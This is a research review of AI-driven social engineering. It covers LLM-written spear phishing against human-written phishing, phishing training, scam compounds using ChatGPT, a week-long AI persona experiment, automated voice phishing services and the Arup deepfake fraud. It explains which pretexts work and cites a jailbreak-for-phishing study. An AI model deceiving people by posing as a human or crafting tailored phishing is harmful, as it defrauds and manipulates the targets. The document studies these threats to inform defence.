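However, these results do not measure behavior. Participants knew the emails were simulated, saw no genuine mail alongside them, and could not choose to ignore a message. They still answered "open the link" 37% of the time, which suggests they were judging plausibility more than predicting what they would do. The difference between levels is informative, but the 43% figure is not a forecast. *SpearSim*, an earlier experiment that Francia and colleagues describe, did find that people who knew more about a target wrote messages that deceived more recipients, but its writers were human and could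 choose which facts to use.

### Social media as a source

Personal accounts contain more about someone's life than a staff page does, so they can supply richer profiles. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) had five language models write nearly 18,000 emails based on posts from 200 public Instagram accounts, but did not send any of the emails.

Most of what the models could use came from the first few posts. The researchers measured how much each additional post added to the variety of the text, and by the tenth the gain was close to zero. New names of people, places and organizations kept appearing, roughly one every two posts, but they added no new kinds of information. The researchers conclude that 10 to 15 posts per person are enough.

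Very little of even that information reached the emails. A typical account yielded eight or nine names, while the emails contained between 17 and 50, most of which the model had invented. The model used only one or two real facts about the person, such as a musical hobby or a recent trip, and built the rest of the story around them.

In a test with 70 raters, the AI-written phishing emails scored 2.75 out of 5 for suspiciousness, while real phishing emails from an industry archive scored 4.44. The raters who saw the AI-written emails gave genuine office emails 3.11, so they found the phishing slightly less suspicious. But they were judging messages addressed to someone else. A stranger can't know that a festival or a mutual friend doesn't exist, while the account's owner might notice at once. The archive emails were also much worse written. AI judges rated the language natural in only 51%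 of them, compared with practically all of the AI-written ones. The test therefore doesn't separate the effect of personalization from that of good prose. It shows that a model can make an email look personal to an outsider, which is easier than making it fit the recipient.

### Knowing the person or knowing the job

The gain seems to come mostly from how well the message fits the target, not from how much information it uses. The long profiles in Braunschweig didn't produce the most clicks, and participants in the survey didn't respond to their job responsibilities. Maroni's very small field test adds a little more evidence. Of the 28 students who got a personalized email, 14 got a topic that matched their real interests, and seven of them clicked. Of the 14 who got an irrelevant or generic topic, one clicked. None of the five students whom the system called by the wrong name clicked, although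 with so few people that could easily be luck. The difference between matched and unmatched topics is hard to dismiss, even though Maroni didn't assign topics at random and students with a clear online presence may differ from the rest.

A phishing email can fit its target even if the attacker knows little about the individual. Hillman (2023) found that employees of an Israeli financial institution were more likely to click on phishing tests with personalized phrasing, which agrees with the other field results. But *Impact of AI Personalization on Email Clicks and Conversions*, a Utrecht master's thesis, found that in a phishing drill at a professional services company, more people completed the requested action when the AI had tailored the email to the organization than when it had tailored it to the individual. The thesis suggests that very personal emails sometimes arouse mistrust. The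 result comes from one drill at one company, but it measures completed actions, which are closer to what an attacker wants than clicks, the last step measured in the Braunschweig experiment.

One well-chosen fact can also help an attacker more than a long profile. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues cite an older experiment in which messages that drew on the recipient's social network succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 16% for messages that did not. The coworker's name in the survey seems to have worked in a similar way. Knowing whom someone trusts is knowledge specific to that person, so results like these support the strong version of the claim.

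On the whole, though, the evidence favors a more modest version of that claim. The thief needed to know that the clerk pays a builder's invoices, that a warehouse is going up, and who would normally write to her about it. Most of that is true of any accounts clerk whose employer is building something, so an attacker can learn it once and use it on many companies, much as a phishing kit reuses a login page. Good judgment about which of the available facts will make a request seem routine is scarcer. The small models in Braunschweig had plenty of facts but were not very good at choosing among them.

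## AI-written phishing messages against human-written ones

In an experiment in Braunschweig, a human writer clearly beat the AI models, while other experiments have found the two about equal. The results differ partly because of what each writer had to do.

### What makes a request believable

The psychologist Robert Cialdini grouped techniques of influence into six categories: authority, scarcity, liking, social proof, reciprocity and consistency. Phishing emails use several of these. An email may appear to come from a boss to convey authority, set a deadline to create urgency, imitate a familiar colleague or brand, or offer a reward such as a gift card. According to research reviewed in *A Phish Scale* (Steves, Greene and Theofanos, 2019), urgency takes up readers' attention, so they judge the message by its surface and miss details such as a wrong sender address.

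An offer that attracts some people can make others suspicious. When Heiding, Schneier and colleagues asked people why they had or hadn't clicked on a gift card offer (*Devising and Detecting Phishing*, 2023), some said they wanted the reward and others said the company would never give things away for free. Earlier workplace research at NIST suggests that the reaction depends largely on what the recipient expects. People who paid invoices as part of their job noticed the convincing parts of a fake invoice email and discounted the suspicious parts, while people who didn't handle invoices noticed the suspicious parts.

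The NIST Phish Scale, which rates how hard a phishing email is to spot, builds on this finding. Employers use it to interpret the results of phishing drills. The current version, described in the *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023), has two parts. The first is a count of visible cues, and emails with fewer cues are harder to spot. The guide lists 23 kinds of cue, including spelling errors, disguised links, threats and limited-time offers. It classes up to 8 cues as few, 9 to 14 as some, and 15 or more as many.

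The second part, premise alignment, measures how well the email's story fits its audience. The rater gives 0 to 8 points for each of five elements and combines them:

alignment = workplace process + relevance to the job + current events + worry about not clicking − relevant training or warnings

A total of 18 or more means strong alignment, and 10 or less means weak alignment. An email with strong alignment is rated "very difficult" to spot, or "moderately difficult" if it has many cues.

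Steves and colleagues graded a phishing email sent to 73 people in a NIST unit that handled orders and invoices. A fictitious colleague addressed them by name and asked them to pay an attached invoice. The email had eight cues that it was phishing, including an attachment whose file type didn't match the description in the text. The researchers used an earlier version of the scale, without points, and rated the email's alignment with the recipients' work as high. The story fitted the work of about a third of the unit very closely, and everyone there was watching for unpaid invoices after a recent incident with a real one. Eight cues and high alignment made the email "very difficult" to detect, and 15 people (20.5%) clicked. A fake order confirmation sent to the same unit had 18 cues and medium alignment. That made it "moderately difficult", and 6 of 66 people (9.1%) clicked.

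The scale is only a rough guide. The researchers considered these click rates when they set the boundaries between few, some and many cues, which partly explains the good fit. In two larger drills, each with about 5,000 staff, a Valentine's card with low alignment drew slightly more clicks (11.0%) than a security warning with medium alignment (8.7%).

The scale also counts urgency and posing as an authority figure as cues that can give an email away. An attacker whose story fits the recipient's work may hardly need them. The warehouse thief's email, for example, would score highly for imitating a workplace process and for relevance to the job.

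### From a wide gap to a tie

Heiding and colleagues recruited 112 people through flyers and mailing lists at a university, offering a $5 gift card and telling them to expect targeted marketing emails. They randomly divided the participants into four groups of about 28 and sent each group an email offering a Starbucks gift card. The first group got an existing phishing email, the second got one written by GPT-4, and the third got one the researchers wrote using the V-Triad, a set of criteria from a book by their co-author Arun Vishwanath. Under the V-Triad, an email should look credible, suit the recipient's circumstances, and work the way such emails normally do. The fourth group got an email written using both GPT-4 and the V-Triad.

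The follow-up experiment, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, had 101 participants, recruited in much the same way and again told to expect marketing emails. This time, GPT-4o researched each person in the AI groups and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote each a separate email. The human experts wrote one email for their whole group, in which an eminent researcher offered a limited number of places on a cross-disciplinary project. The journal version came out in 2026, but the same results had appeared in a December 2024 preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, so the two papers describe a single experiment with 2024 models.

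| Kind of email | Clicked, 2023 experiment | Clicked, follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing (control) | 19–28% | 12% (3 of 26) |
| Human experts | 69–79% | 54% (13 of 24) |
| AI alone | 30–44% | 54% (14 of 26) |
| AI with human help | 43–81% | 56% (14 of 25) |

The lower 2023 figures count everyone, while the higher ones exclude people who neither clicked nor answered the survey afterwards. In 2023, anyone who didn't click got the same email again three days later.

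The 2023 gap between GPT-4 and the experts is weaker evidence of a difference in understanding people than it seems. The experts' email had a logo and named the recipients' university, which GPT-4's email didn't name. The combined version had both and did much better. None of the emails was tailored to an individual beyond using the recipient's name.

The follow-up's tie is also weak evidence that AI and expert emails work equally well. The AI group had 26 people, so the 95% confidence interval for its 54% click rate runs from 35% to 71%, and the experts' interval is almost the same. Either side could really have been about 25 points better. In 11 of the experts' 24 emails, the link accidentally covered most of the remaining text. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the 13 who got the email as intended. That difference could easily be luck, but it shows how much a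 few people can change the result.

The experiment shows that AI emails beat ordinary phishing by a wide margin, but it is less clear how much AI had improved since 2023. The click rate rose for AI emails but fell for the experts' emails, probably in part because the offer changed from free coffee to a research project. The researchers also judged that 71% of the AI emails needed no changes, up from 25% in 2023, but the 2023 percentages are all multiples of 25, which suggests a sample of about four emails.

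About 40% of the participants who explained their reaction to the AI emails said that personalization had made them trust the message more, compared with about 20% for the experts' email. Yet the experts got the same click rate by sending everyone the same email. For a fairly uniform group such as students and researchers, a well-chosen invitation may work as well as researching each person. This probably made the experts' email strong competition for the AI, though the researchers who ran the study doubt that it would have worked on a more varied audience.

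A click rate of 54% is also far from typical. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) describes a study that sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers from two seniors' organizations in California. Twelve people (11%) clicked a link, which amounts to 4.5% of the emails sent. The paper calls these people "compromised", though they had only opened a link. The emails came from templates and didn't draw on research into each person, and the volunteers knew they were in a study about email, which may have made them more careful. The study shows that AI-written phishing can deceive some older people, but it included no human-written emails, so it can't show which kind works better.

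### The same pretext from two writers

*Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger comparison. The researchers worked with the security team of a large US university that already ran monthly phishing drills, and tested 9,129 employees without asking for individual consent. Lateral phishing comes from inside an organization, usually from an account the attacker has taken over, so the emails bypassed the university's filters. GPT-4 and a professional with a background in communications each wrote one email for each of three pretexts, working from the same instructions. (The abstract says "professionals", but the methods describe one.) The researchers then edited the human drafts slightly to match GPT-4's in sender, subject, urgency and degree of personalization.

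| Pretext | Clicked: human | Clicked: AI | Entered data: human | Entered data: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor asks about professional development | 21.7% | 21.3% | 10.6% | 11.1% |
| Reserve glasses for the solar eclipse | 6.7% | 10.3% | 2.5% | 4.2% |
| Remote job offer | 4.5% | 4.8% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| All | 10.9% | 12.2% | 4.8% | 5.4% |

Overall, the share of recipients who clicked differed by only 1.2 percentage points between GPT-4's emails and the human writer's. Bethany and colleagues mark this difference as statistically significant, but it falls just short in an ordinary two-sided test. With about 4,500 recipients in each group, a large advantage for the human writer on these emails is very unlikely. GPT-4's eclipse email clearly did better than the human-written one, but each writer produced only one email per pretext, so this may reflect no more than one good draft.

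The pretext mattered far more than the writer. The supervisor's request drew 4.6 times as many clicks as the job offer, while the biggest gap between writers was a factor of about 1.6. Half of those who opened the supervisor's link then entered data, compared with 23% for the job offer, so clicks alone understate the difference between the pretexts.

Of the 463 people who entered data, 34 answered a questionnaire. On average, they rated the internal address as the strongest influence on their decision (4.77 out of 5), followed by confidence in the sender's identity (4.51) and relevance (4.35). Urgency came last, at 3.43. A few had talked about professional development with their supervisor that same day. The group is small and self-selected, but its answers fit the click rates.

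The researchers fixed the pretexts in advance, so they tested only whether GPT-4 or humans wrote better messages for a given pretext. By 2024, that part of the work no longer needed a skilled human writer. The experiment did not test whether GPT-4 would have thought of using the supervisor in a pretext.

### Why Heiding found a tie and Czybik didn't

In their Braunschweig experiment, Czybik and colleagues found that human-written emails drew 2.4 times as many clicks as AI-written ones by the published rates, or 2.3 times by the corrected rates. Their experiment differed from Heiding's follow-up in almost every way that could affect the comparison.

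| | Heiding's follow-up | Braunschweig |
|---|---|---|
| AI writer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Small models on the researchers' own hardware |
| AI's starting information | The person's affiliation and field | An email address |
| Human email | One for the whole group | One per person, seven minutes each |
| Recipients | Paid volunteers | University staff in regular training |
| What they had been told | To expect marketing emails | That a phishing exercise was coming |
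| Clicked on AI email | 14 of 26 | 330 of 3,177 |
| Clicked on human email | 13 of 24 | 24 of 99 |

Some of the apparent conflict comes from comparing ratios of click rates. If 54% of people click on the AI's email, human experts can't do 2.4 times as well, because that would be 130%. Comparing odds, the number of people who clicked divided by the number who didn't, avoids this problem. In Braunschweig, the odds of a click were 2.8 times as high for the human's emails as for the AI's. The same advantage in Heiding's experiment would have given the experts a click rate of about 76%. Heiding's groups had about 25 people each, so the true ratio of odds there could plausibly be anywhere from a third to three, which doesn't rule out an expert advantage as large as the one in Braunschweig.

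If the difference is real, the most obvious explanation is the strength of the models. The Braunschweig models were much weaker than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they sometimes blended people with similar names. Heiding's participants stated their affiliation and field, which helped the system find the right person even when the name was common.

The human side differed just as much, since Heiding's experts didn't research anyone individually. Heiding's team found that matching the AI's research and writing by hand would take about 34 minutes per person, based on four targets. But they didn't send participants any emails made this way, so the experiment didn't test the strongest human alternative, an expert who researches each target individually.

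The effects of consent and warning are harder to determine. People who have signed up for a study and expect marketing emails have a reason to open whatever arrives, which probably raised the click rate for every kind of email. That alone wouldn't produce a tie. But staff who know a phishing exercise is coming look for mistakes, which may have hurt the clumsier AI emails more than the human ones. Volunteers who expected marketing would have been more forgiving of them.

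The available data can't separate these explanations, because the model, the starting information, the human's task and the recipients' expectations all differed between the two experiments. Nearly all of these differences would make the AI look better in Heiding's experiment than in Braunschweig. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign people from the same population to receive emails written by weak models, strong models or individually briefed experts.

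The human advantage in Braunschweig most plausibly came from choosing what to say, since GPT-4 matched a professional when both had the same pretext. It is not known whether a person who researches each target would still have that advantage over the leading models of late 2026. Models have improved so much since these experiments that it would be surprising if the advantage were still large for a single email.

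### How much people learn from training

Better-written phishing messages would matter less if employees learned to recognize phishing. Employers usually try to teach this with embedded training, which immediately shows a page of advice to anyone who clicks on a simulated phishing email.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested phishing training on more than 19,500 employees of a large Californian healthcare organization over eight months. It compared four kinds of training with a control group that saw only an error page when they clicked. Training reduced the average failure rate by only 2%. The choice of email made much more difference. The least effective emails caught 1–2% of recipients, and the most effective caught over 30%. Staff who had recently completed the annual security course did no better than those who had taken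 it longer ago.

One reason is that few people took in the training. More than half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds, and staff completed fewer than 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click a phishing link next time, but they may already have been more careful.

Other trials of training are no more encouraging. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that embedded training could even make people more susceptible to phishing. Warnings attached to suspicious emails did help. According to Ho and colleagues, a later and smaller trial by Lain's team found a slight benefit from training, but no more than from emails warning staff about the consequences of failing again. This suggests that the lesson added little beyond the reminder. Other studies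 report better results, and *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) describes the literature as contradictory. But many of the positive studies took place in laboratories or had no untrained group for comparison, so a fall in clicks might only mean that the later emails were easier to spot.

Human weakness therefore seems stable across a workforce, though it is less stable in individuals. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 17 phishing drills with 19,341 university employees between 2016 and 2020. Employees who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who hadn't. The paper concludes that most repeat clicking reflects lasting differences between people, such as their job or technical knowledge. It estimates that the click itself, together with the advice page that followed, raised the chance of clicking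 again by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The raw gap is about 11 points, so the conclusion is safe only if the true effect lies in the lower part of the estimated range.

Even so, habitual clickers account for a minority of clicks. About 12% of recipients clicked in a typical drill, so by these rates roughly three-quarters of the clicks in a drill came from people who had not clicked in the previous one. In the healthcare trial, over 56% of staff clicked at least once in eight months. An employer therefore can't solve the problem by finding and retraining a few gullible people. For an attacker, whether the email's story fits matters more than who receives it. A recent click roughly doubles the chance that someone will click again, while the best phishing emails catch at least 15 times as many people as the worst.

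## Holding a conversation until the target complies

A phishing email only has to convince its reader once, but in the warehouse fraud, the clerk wrote back to ask why the account had changed. The thief had to reply as a project manager would, without contradicting the first message. In a longer fraud, the deceiver has to maintain an invented identity for days or weeks, remember what the target has said, answer doubts as they arise, and judge when the target is ready for the request.

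Each exchange gives the target another chance to lose interest or grow suspicious. If 2% of targets do so each time, only about 36% are still talking after 50 exchanges (0.98 to the power of 50). The real risk varies, since people usually trust someone more after a week than on the first day. A target who raises an objection also shows the deceiver what still needs answering. According to advice from the security firm Mandiant, passed on by the North Carolina Department of Information Technology (2026), attacks where a live person steers the conversation also hold up much better against automated defenses.

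### How scam compounds divide the work

Gressel and colleagues' study of romance-baiting gives the fullest account of who does this work. In this fraud, a stranger befriends or courts the victim by text for weeks and then recommends a fake investment site. Between 2022 and 2025, the researchers interviewed 145 insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors, and 30 held other positions, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist.

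The insiders described three stages. Workers first message large numbers of strangers, often pretending to have the wrong number. They then build trust with the people who answer. When a target seems ready to invest, the worker hands the conversation to someone senior, who extracts the money. The researchers counted 127 insiders who described systematic handovers. One former worker did not know how the final stage worked because they had always passed the target to another team by then.

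The researchers mapped one division in Myanmar, with about 300 staff, using floor plans that trafficking victims drew and figures that its personnel department confirmed. In that division, 87% of staff worked on the first two stages. The other 13%, about 40 people, handled extraction, management, money laundering and technical infrastructure. The 87% figure comes from this division alone, although the paper's abstract presents it as the share of scam labor in general.

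Most of the conversation followed a playbook, so compounds could use recruits with no experience. A Malaysian survivor said "we just had to copy and paste", but also described extensive training in manipulation, including a personality test. One worker played a successful woman in the beauty industry because most men wouldn't ask about the details, which left fewer chances for a contradiction. In the first few conversations, workers had to find out each target's age, job, family, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience. The team then dropped people who had little money, seldom replied or kept raising doubts.

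From late 2024, the researchers also asked about AI. All 34 insiders they interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. They routinely used it to translate, adjust the tone of a message, and draft replies from the chat history. Fewer than 35% described pilots that went further, such as one worker using AI to answer several targets at once. There were some reports of AI automating the first contact, but none of it running the whole trust-building stage. Insiders said this was mainly because trafficked workers were still cheaper than the models. The researchers found their interviewees through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts, so their answers can't be used to estimate how many workers across the industry use AI, but the practice was clearly common.

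### What the 87% measures

These figures fit the weak version of the claim, that better software adds little. A compound can buy a copied investment platform cheaply, but it needs hundreds of people to talk to victims. However, headcount measures how much time a task takes, not how difficult it is. A call center employs far more people to answer phones than to maintain the phone system, regardless of which job is harder.

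The same evidence counts against the strong version of the claim, that the bottleneck is an accurate model of each target. If it were, a compound could hardly rely on coerced recruits working from a playbook. Compounds also replace a good deal of persuasion with screening. Winning over a doubtful target takes someone who understands the doubt, but a compound can move on to somebody else instead.

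AP's *How global scammers in Myanmar use US tech to fleece people* (2026) describes Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man whom traffickers took to a compound in Myanmar. He posed as a 28-year-old woman from Singapore, had four days to make each victim fall in love, and chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift. Even a twelve-hour shift would leave about seven minutes per person. His records list some 50,000 targets in a month, so most presumably never got beyond the opening messages.

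A playbook contains mostly general knowledge of people, which someone can write down once and use on thousands of targets. Scripts may not cover everything. One victim, who refused to invest for a long time, told Gressel and colleagues that the scammer praised this caution, apologized for any discomfort, and then suggested that the victim help manage his account and decide how much to put in. The suggestion suited a cautious person very well, although a good playbook could include it too.

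The final stage is the best evidence for the strong version. Insiders said compounds leave it to their most skilled staff because it takes improvisation, close attention to the victim's emotions and quick answers to resistance. But the bosses have another reason to keep coerced workers away from the money, since someone held against their will might steal it or warn the victim. The interviews don't show how much each reason matters. Gressel and colleagues expect people to keep this stage even after AI takes over the first two.

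### A week of texting with an AI

The same researchers tested whether an AI agent could build trust on its own. They recruited volunteers from a university community for a study of how people form relationships online. For seven days, each volunteer spent at least 15 minutes a day exchanging WhatsApp messages with each of two partners. One partner was a university employee and the other was an AI agent that ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The volunteers believed both were human. Both partners followed a plan based on real scammers' playbooks, and on the last day each tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app.

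Of the 22 people who finished, ten (46%) did what the AI asked and four (18%) did what the human asked. Participants also reported more trust in the AI overall (p = 0.007, so a difference this large would rarely arise by chance). The AI's lead was clearest on emotional trust and feeling connected, but its lead on reliability was small enough to be chance. Participants sent the AI 70% to 80% of their messages, and several praised it as a good listener.

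Ordinary software stored summaries of earlier days, passed them to the model with the latest messages, and helped decide when to restart a conversation that had gone quiet. The researchers wrote the persona and each day's topics and fixed the day of the request, so its timing did not depend on the model.

The model's part was to keep the conversation going and deal with doubts, and its mistakes, some of them glaring, did surprisingly little harm. It sometimes forgot a participant's name or introduced itself a second time, but people accepted the excuse that it was forgetful. One participant asked whether the partner was using AI to write his answers and believed his explanation that he was typing between work projects. Perfect consistency seems to matter less once the target enjoys the conversation and has no reason to expect a machine.

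The comparison with humans is much weaker evidence. The paper calls the difference in compliance significant but reports no test of it. Everyone got both requests, so a test would depend on the people who obeyed one partner and refused the other. The published percentages don't show how many of the four people who obeyed the human also obeyed the AI. A gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if all four did, and about 18% of the time if none did.

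Another ten people enrolled but withdrew, for lack of time or interest. Each participant talked with both the AI and the human, so the withdrawals don't automatically favor the AI, but they left a group who liked chatting with strangers. Counting everyone who enrolled, 31% complied with the AI and 13% with the human.

The human partners were also beginners. They had six hours of training and chatted as part of their regular jobs, while a real scammer may have months of practice and faces punishment for missing a quota. The researchers acknowledge that real scammers would probably have done better. The AI was available all day and replied within minutes, so some of its advantage may have come from patience and availability, which are easy to automate and require no particular insight into the other person.

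The most serious flaw is that the human and AI partners recommended different apps for different reasons. The human suggested a puzzle game, while the AI suggested a productivity app that it claimed to have helped improve. The AI had mentioned the project two days earlier, so installing the app was a favor to a friend. In the university phishing drills described above, changing the pretext changed the click rate by a factor of up to 4.6. The human and AI results here differed by a factor of 2.5, so the choice of app and story could account for the whole difference.

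Installing a free app is also a much smaller request than investing one's savings, and both partners had introduced themselves as part of the study team, which gave people a reason to trust them. The experiment shows that models from early 2025 could keep up an invented persona for a week, but not that they did it better than people. Models have improved a great deal since. Once the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly guessed which. The researchers attributed this to hindsight, but it also means there were signs to notice.

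This stage of a scam is hard for automatic filters to detect because nothing in it looks like a crime. Gressel and colleagues ran three companies' filters on 250 simulated week-long romance-baiting conversations, which ended before anyone asked for money and so contained only friendly talk. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6% of simulated tax scams but only 2% of these conversations. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8%, but for the wrong reasons. For example, it classified an affectionate joke as harassment.

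### Automated phone calls

A phone call is shorter than a romance scam, but it leaves no time to compose an answer. *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (2024) showed that AI agents could carry out the actions that common phone scams require. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues tested whether 240 paid volunteers would go along with such calls.

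The volunteers played the secretary of an invented company and had its public and sensitive details in front of them. Each took three calls from a system built on GPT-4 Turbo, not knowing the callers were automated. Two calls were harmless. In the third, the caller posed as a business partner, an IT specialist or a personnel officer and tried to get one piece of sensitive information. The researchers ran the experiment in four rounds of 60 people, with a stronger warning each time. The table shows how many people out of 20 disclosed each item.

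| Warning given | Chief executive's number | Social security number | Password | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only told to be professional | 18 | 14 | 14 | 77% |
| Told not to give confidential information to unknown callers | 17 | 10 | 8 | 58% |
| Also given examples of such information | 8 | 8 | 7 | 38% |
| Also told of earlier phone attacks on the company | 6 | 8 | 6 | 33% |

Overall, 124 people (52%) disclosed what the caller wanted. The examples in the third round included direct phone numbers, and disclosures of the chief executive's number fell from 17 to 8. Many people in the second round may not have realized that the number was confidential. If so, a clear rule partly protected the later groups without their having to get better at judging callers.

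These rates probably overstate the danger to a real company. The information was fictitious, nobody had anything to lose, and the volunteers had agreed to help callers as part of a paid task. The experiment also had no human callers, so it can't show whether the AI was better or worse than a person.

Of the 116 people who disclosed nothing useful on the calls, 48 offered to transfer the caller or asked for an email rather than flatly refusing, and the system then hung up. A persistent human might have tried again, but a transfer or an email would also have given the company a second chance to notice the fraud. Longer calls succeeded slightly less often, perhaps because they gave people time to think or because reluctant people ask more questions.

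The system usually improvised well, but sometimes badly. When one participant asked for the chief executive's name, it invented one, and the participant ended the call. On another call, it introduced itself by the participant's name. Afterwards, 82% of participants said they had recognized the AI immediately or after a few exchanges. More than half of the participants disclosed something, so many must have done so despite suspecting a machine. In 2024, an attempt cost about 39 cents.

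In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan and Such (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to text chatbots that either did or didn't try to draw out personal information. The chatbots that tried got significantly more of it. The most effective approach used the give and take through which people normally confide in each other, and kept people's sense of risk low. An AI can therefore use conversational skill to get personal information without pretending to be human.

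In a later and much larger voice experiment, *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) gave each of 4,100 American adults one recording or transcript of a scam call and asked how they would respond. Across five kinds of scam, 16.5% said they would or might comply. The rate reached 36.1% for a call in the cloned voice of a sister in distress and was lowest for fake alerts about a bank card or an email account, according to the team's summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*. Because participants couldn't reply to the caller, the experiment didn't test whether the AI could hold a live conversation or handle an objection.

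How persuasive the caller seemed predicted compliance best, better than how human the voice sounded. This result is less informative than it looks, because the same listeners answered questions about persuasiveness and compliance for the same recording, and anyone inclined to comply would naturally call the caller persuasive. The differences between scenarios are more useful. Among the scams that used the same five AI voices, an appeal for donations roughly tripled the odds of compliance compared with the bank-card alert.

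Heiding and colleagues found no sign of superhuman persuasion and conclude that the main danger is the economics of automation. They estimate that a scammer would lose $27 an hour employing a human caller at American wages, but would make $1 to $3 an hour with the best AI systems. Even the most profitable system would need 226 days of nonstop calling to repay an estimated $16,120 in development costs. But scam compounds don't pay American wages, and their insiders still considered trafficked workers cheaper than AI. AI's financial advantage therefore depends on whom it replaces, though it should grow as models get cheaper. Criminals can also share the development cost by renting a finished system, as they do with phishing kits.

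### How much criminals had automated by late 2026

In long romance and investment scams, AI mostly helps human workers talk to more people. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that used AI to do its existing work more efficiently but did not redesign that work around AI. *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (Sophia, 2026) covers OpenAI's February 2026 report on a dating scam that targeted Indonesian men and probably defrauded hundreds of victims a month. The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements and promotional text for a fake dating service.

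AI also makes untrained workers less dependent on a script, because they can ask the model what to say when a target says something unexpected. Okindo, a Kenyan who left a compound on the Thai border in 2025, described using ChatGPT to invent new approaches, some of which worked even on people who had already lost money to fraud, according to Insurance Journal's *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025).

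By mid-2026, scammers were getting this help from specialized software. AP identified two suites in use at Southeast Asian compounds, built mainly on ChatGPT but also on Google's Gemini and other models. One suggests replies and helps a worker manage several chats, and former workers said recruits now need less training, according to IBTimes UK's *'Everyone Is a Robot There'*. The compounds still rely on human operators. A blockchain analysis firm that AP consulted estimated that scammers who bought the software took in tens of millions of dollars, but it isn't clear how much they would have made without it.

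Scammers were also still hiring people to chat. Help Net Security's *OpenAI reveals how criminals used ChatGPT to run scams* (2026) describes another Cambodian network, which used ChatGPT to translate and generate messages in romance, investment, gambling and fake-police scams. It may have reached hundreds of targets. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Disrupts Poipet Scam Network Using ChatGPT Across Multiple Fraud Schemes* (2026), the network also used ChatGPT to advertise "chatter" jobs with a base salary of $800. Such offers are often bait for forced labor, so the salary may be fictional, but the network evidently wanted more people. OpenAI's reports cover only activity on its own services, so they wouldn't include a group that ran its conversations entirely on a downloaded model.

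Automation is further along for short phone calls. In April 2026, researchers at the security company Abnormal AI described ATHR, a criminal service that costs $4,000 plus a tenth of the profits. According to Help Net Security's *AI platform ATHR makes voice phishing a one-person job*, ATHR emails targets a fake security alert containing a phone number and connects callers to a person or an AI agent. The agent follows a fixed script that ends with a request for a six-digit verification code. Only people who found the alert plausible are likely to call, so most callers are already partly persuaded.

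Group-IB, another security company, found a Mexican service called CallFlow that makes the first call itself. The AI poses as a bank representative, conducts the whole conversation and can run 30 calls at a time, while human managers can listen in. CallFlow runs on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so its developers evidently thought a short call about a bank account didn't need a leading model. Both companies sell protection against such services, and neither reported how many people the AI callers have deceived. CallFlow's control panel displays a success rate, but Group-IB didn't publish it.

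## Impersonation by voice and video, and the checks that stop it

Automated callers like CallFlow's pose as bank employees whom the target has never met. Posing as someone the target knows is harder, because the target remembers how that person looks, sounds and behaves. A deepfake supplies the look and sound. The best-known example is the fraud on the engineering firm Arup in January 2024, though the software played a smaller part in the police account than in most retellings.

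### The fraud at Arup

In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in Arup's Hong Kong office got a message about a secret transaction. It seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain, according to the South China Morning Post's *‘Everyone looked real’*. The employee suspected phishing, according to CNN's report on the police briefing, which Longterm Wiki saved as *Finance Worker Pays Out $25 Million After Video Call with Deepfake 'CFO'*.

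The sender then invited him to a video conference with four to six other people, all of them fake. The Standard's *200m lost following CFOs order in meeting* reports that they included apparent members of the head office's finance staff, whom he recognized. The false chief financial officer spent most of the meeting giving instructions, and the employee spoke only to introduce himself briefly. The meeting then ended abruptly.

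Further payment instructions came by instant message, according to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator in June 2024. The employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) to five local bank accounts over about a week. He discovered the fraud when he contacted the head office. Police received a report on January 29, according to Hong Kong Free Press.

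The police didn't name the company, but Arup identified itself that May, according to the South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*. *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm* (Prakash, 2024) quotes a spokesperson who confirmed that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images but said they had not compromised any internal systems. The case was still open in June 2024, and police don't appear to have announced any arrests since.

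### A recording, according to the police

Many later accounts describe deepfakes that talked with the employee live. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (Xavier, 2025), for example, places the fraud in a "live business meeting" and changes the victim to a bank manager who suspected nothing until the money was gone.

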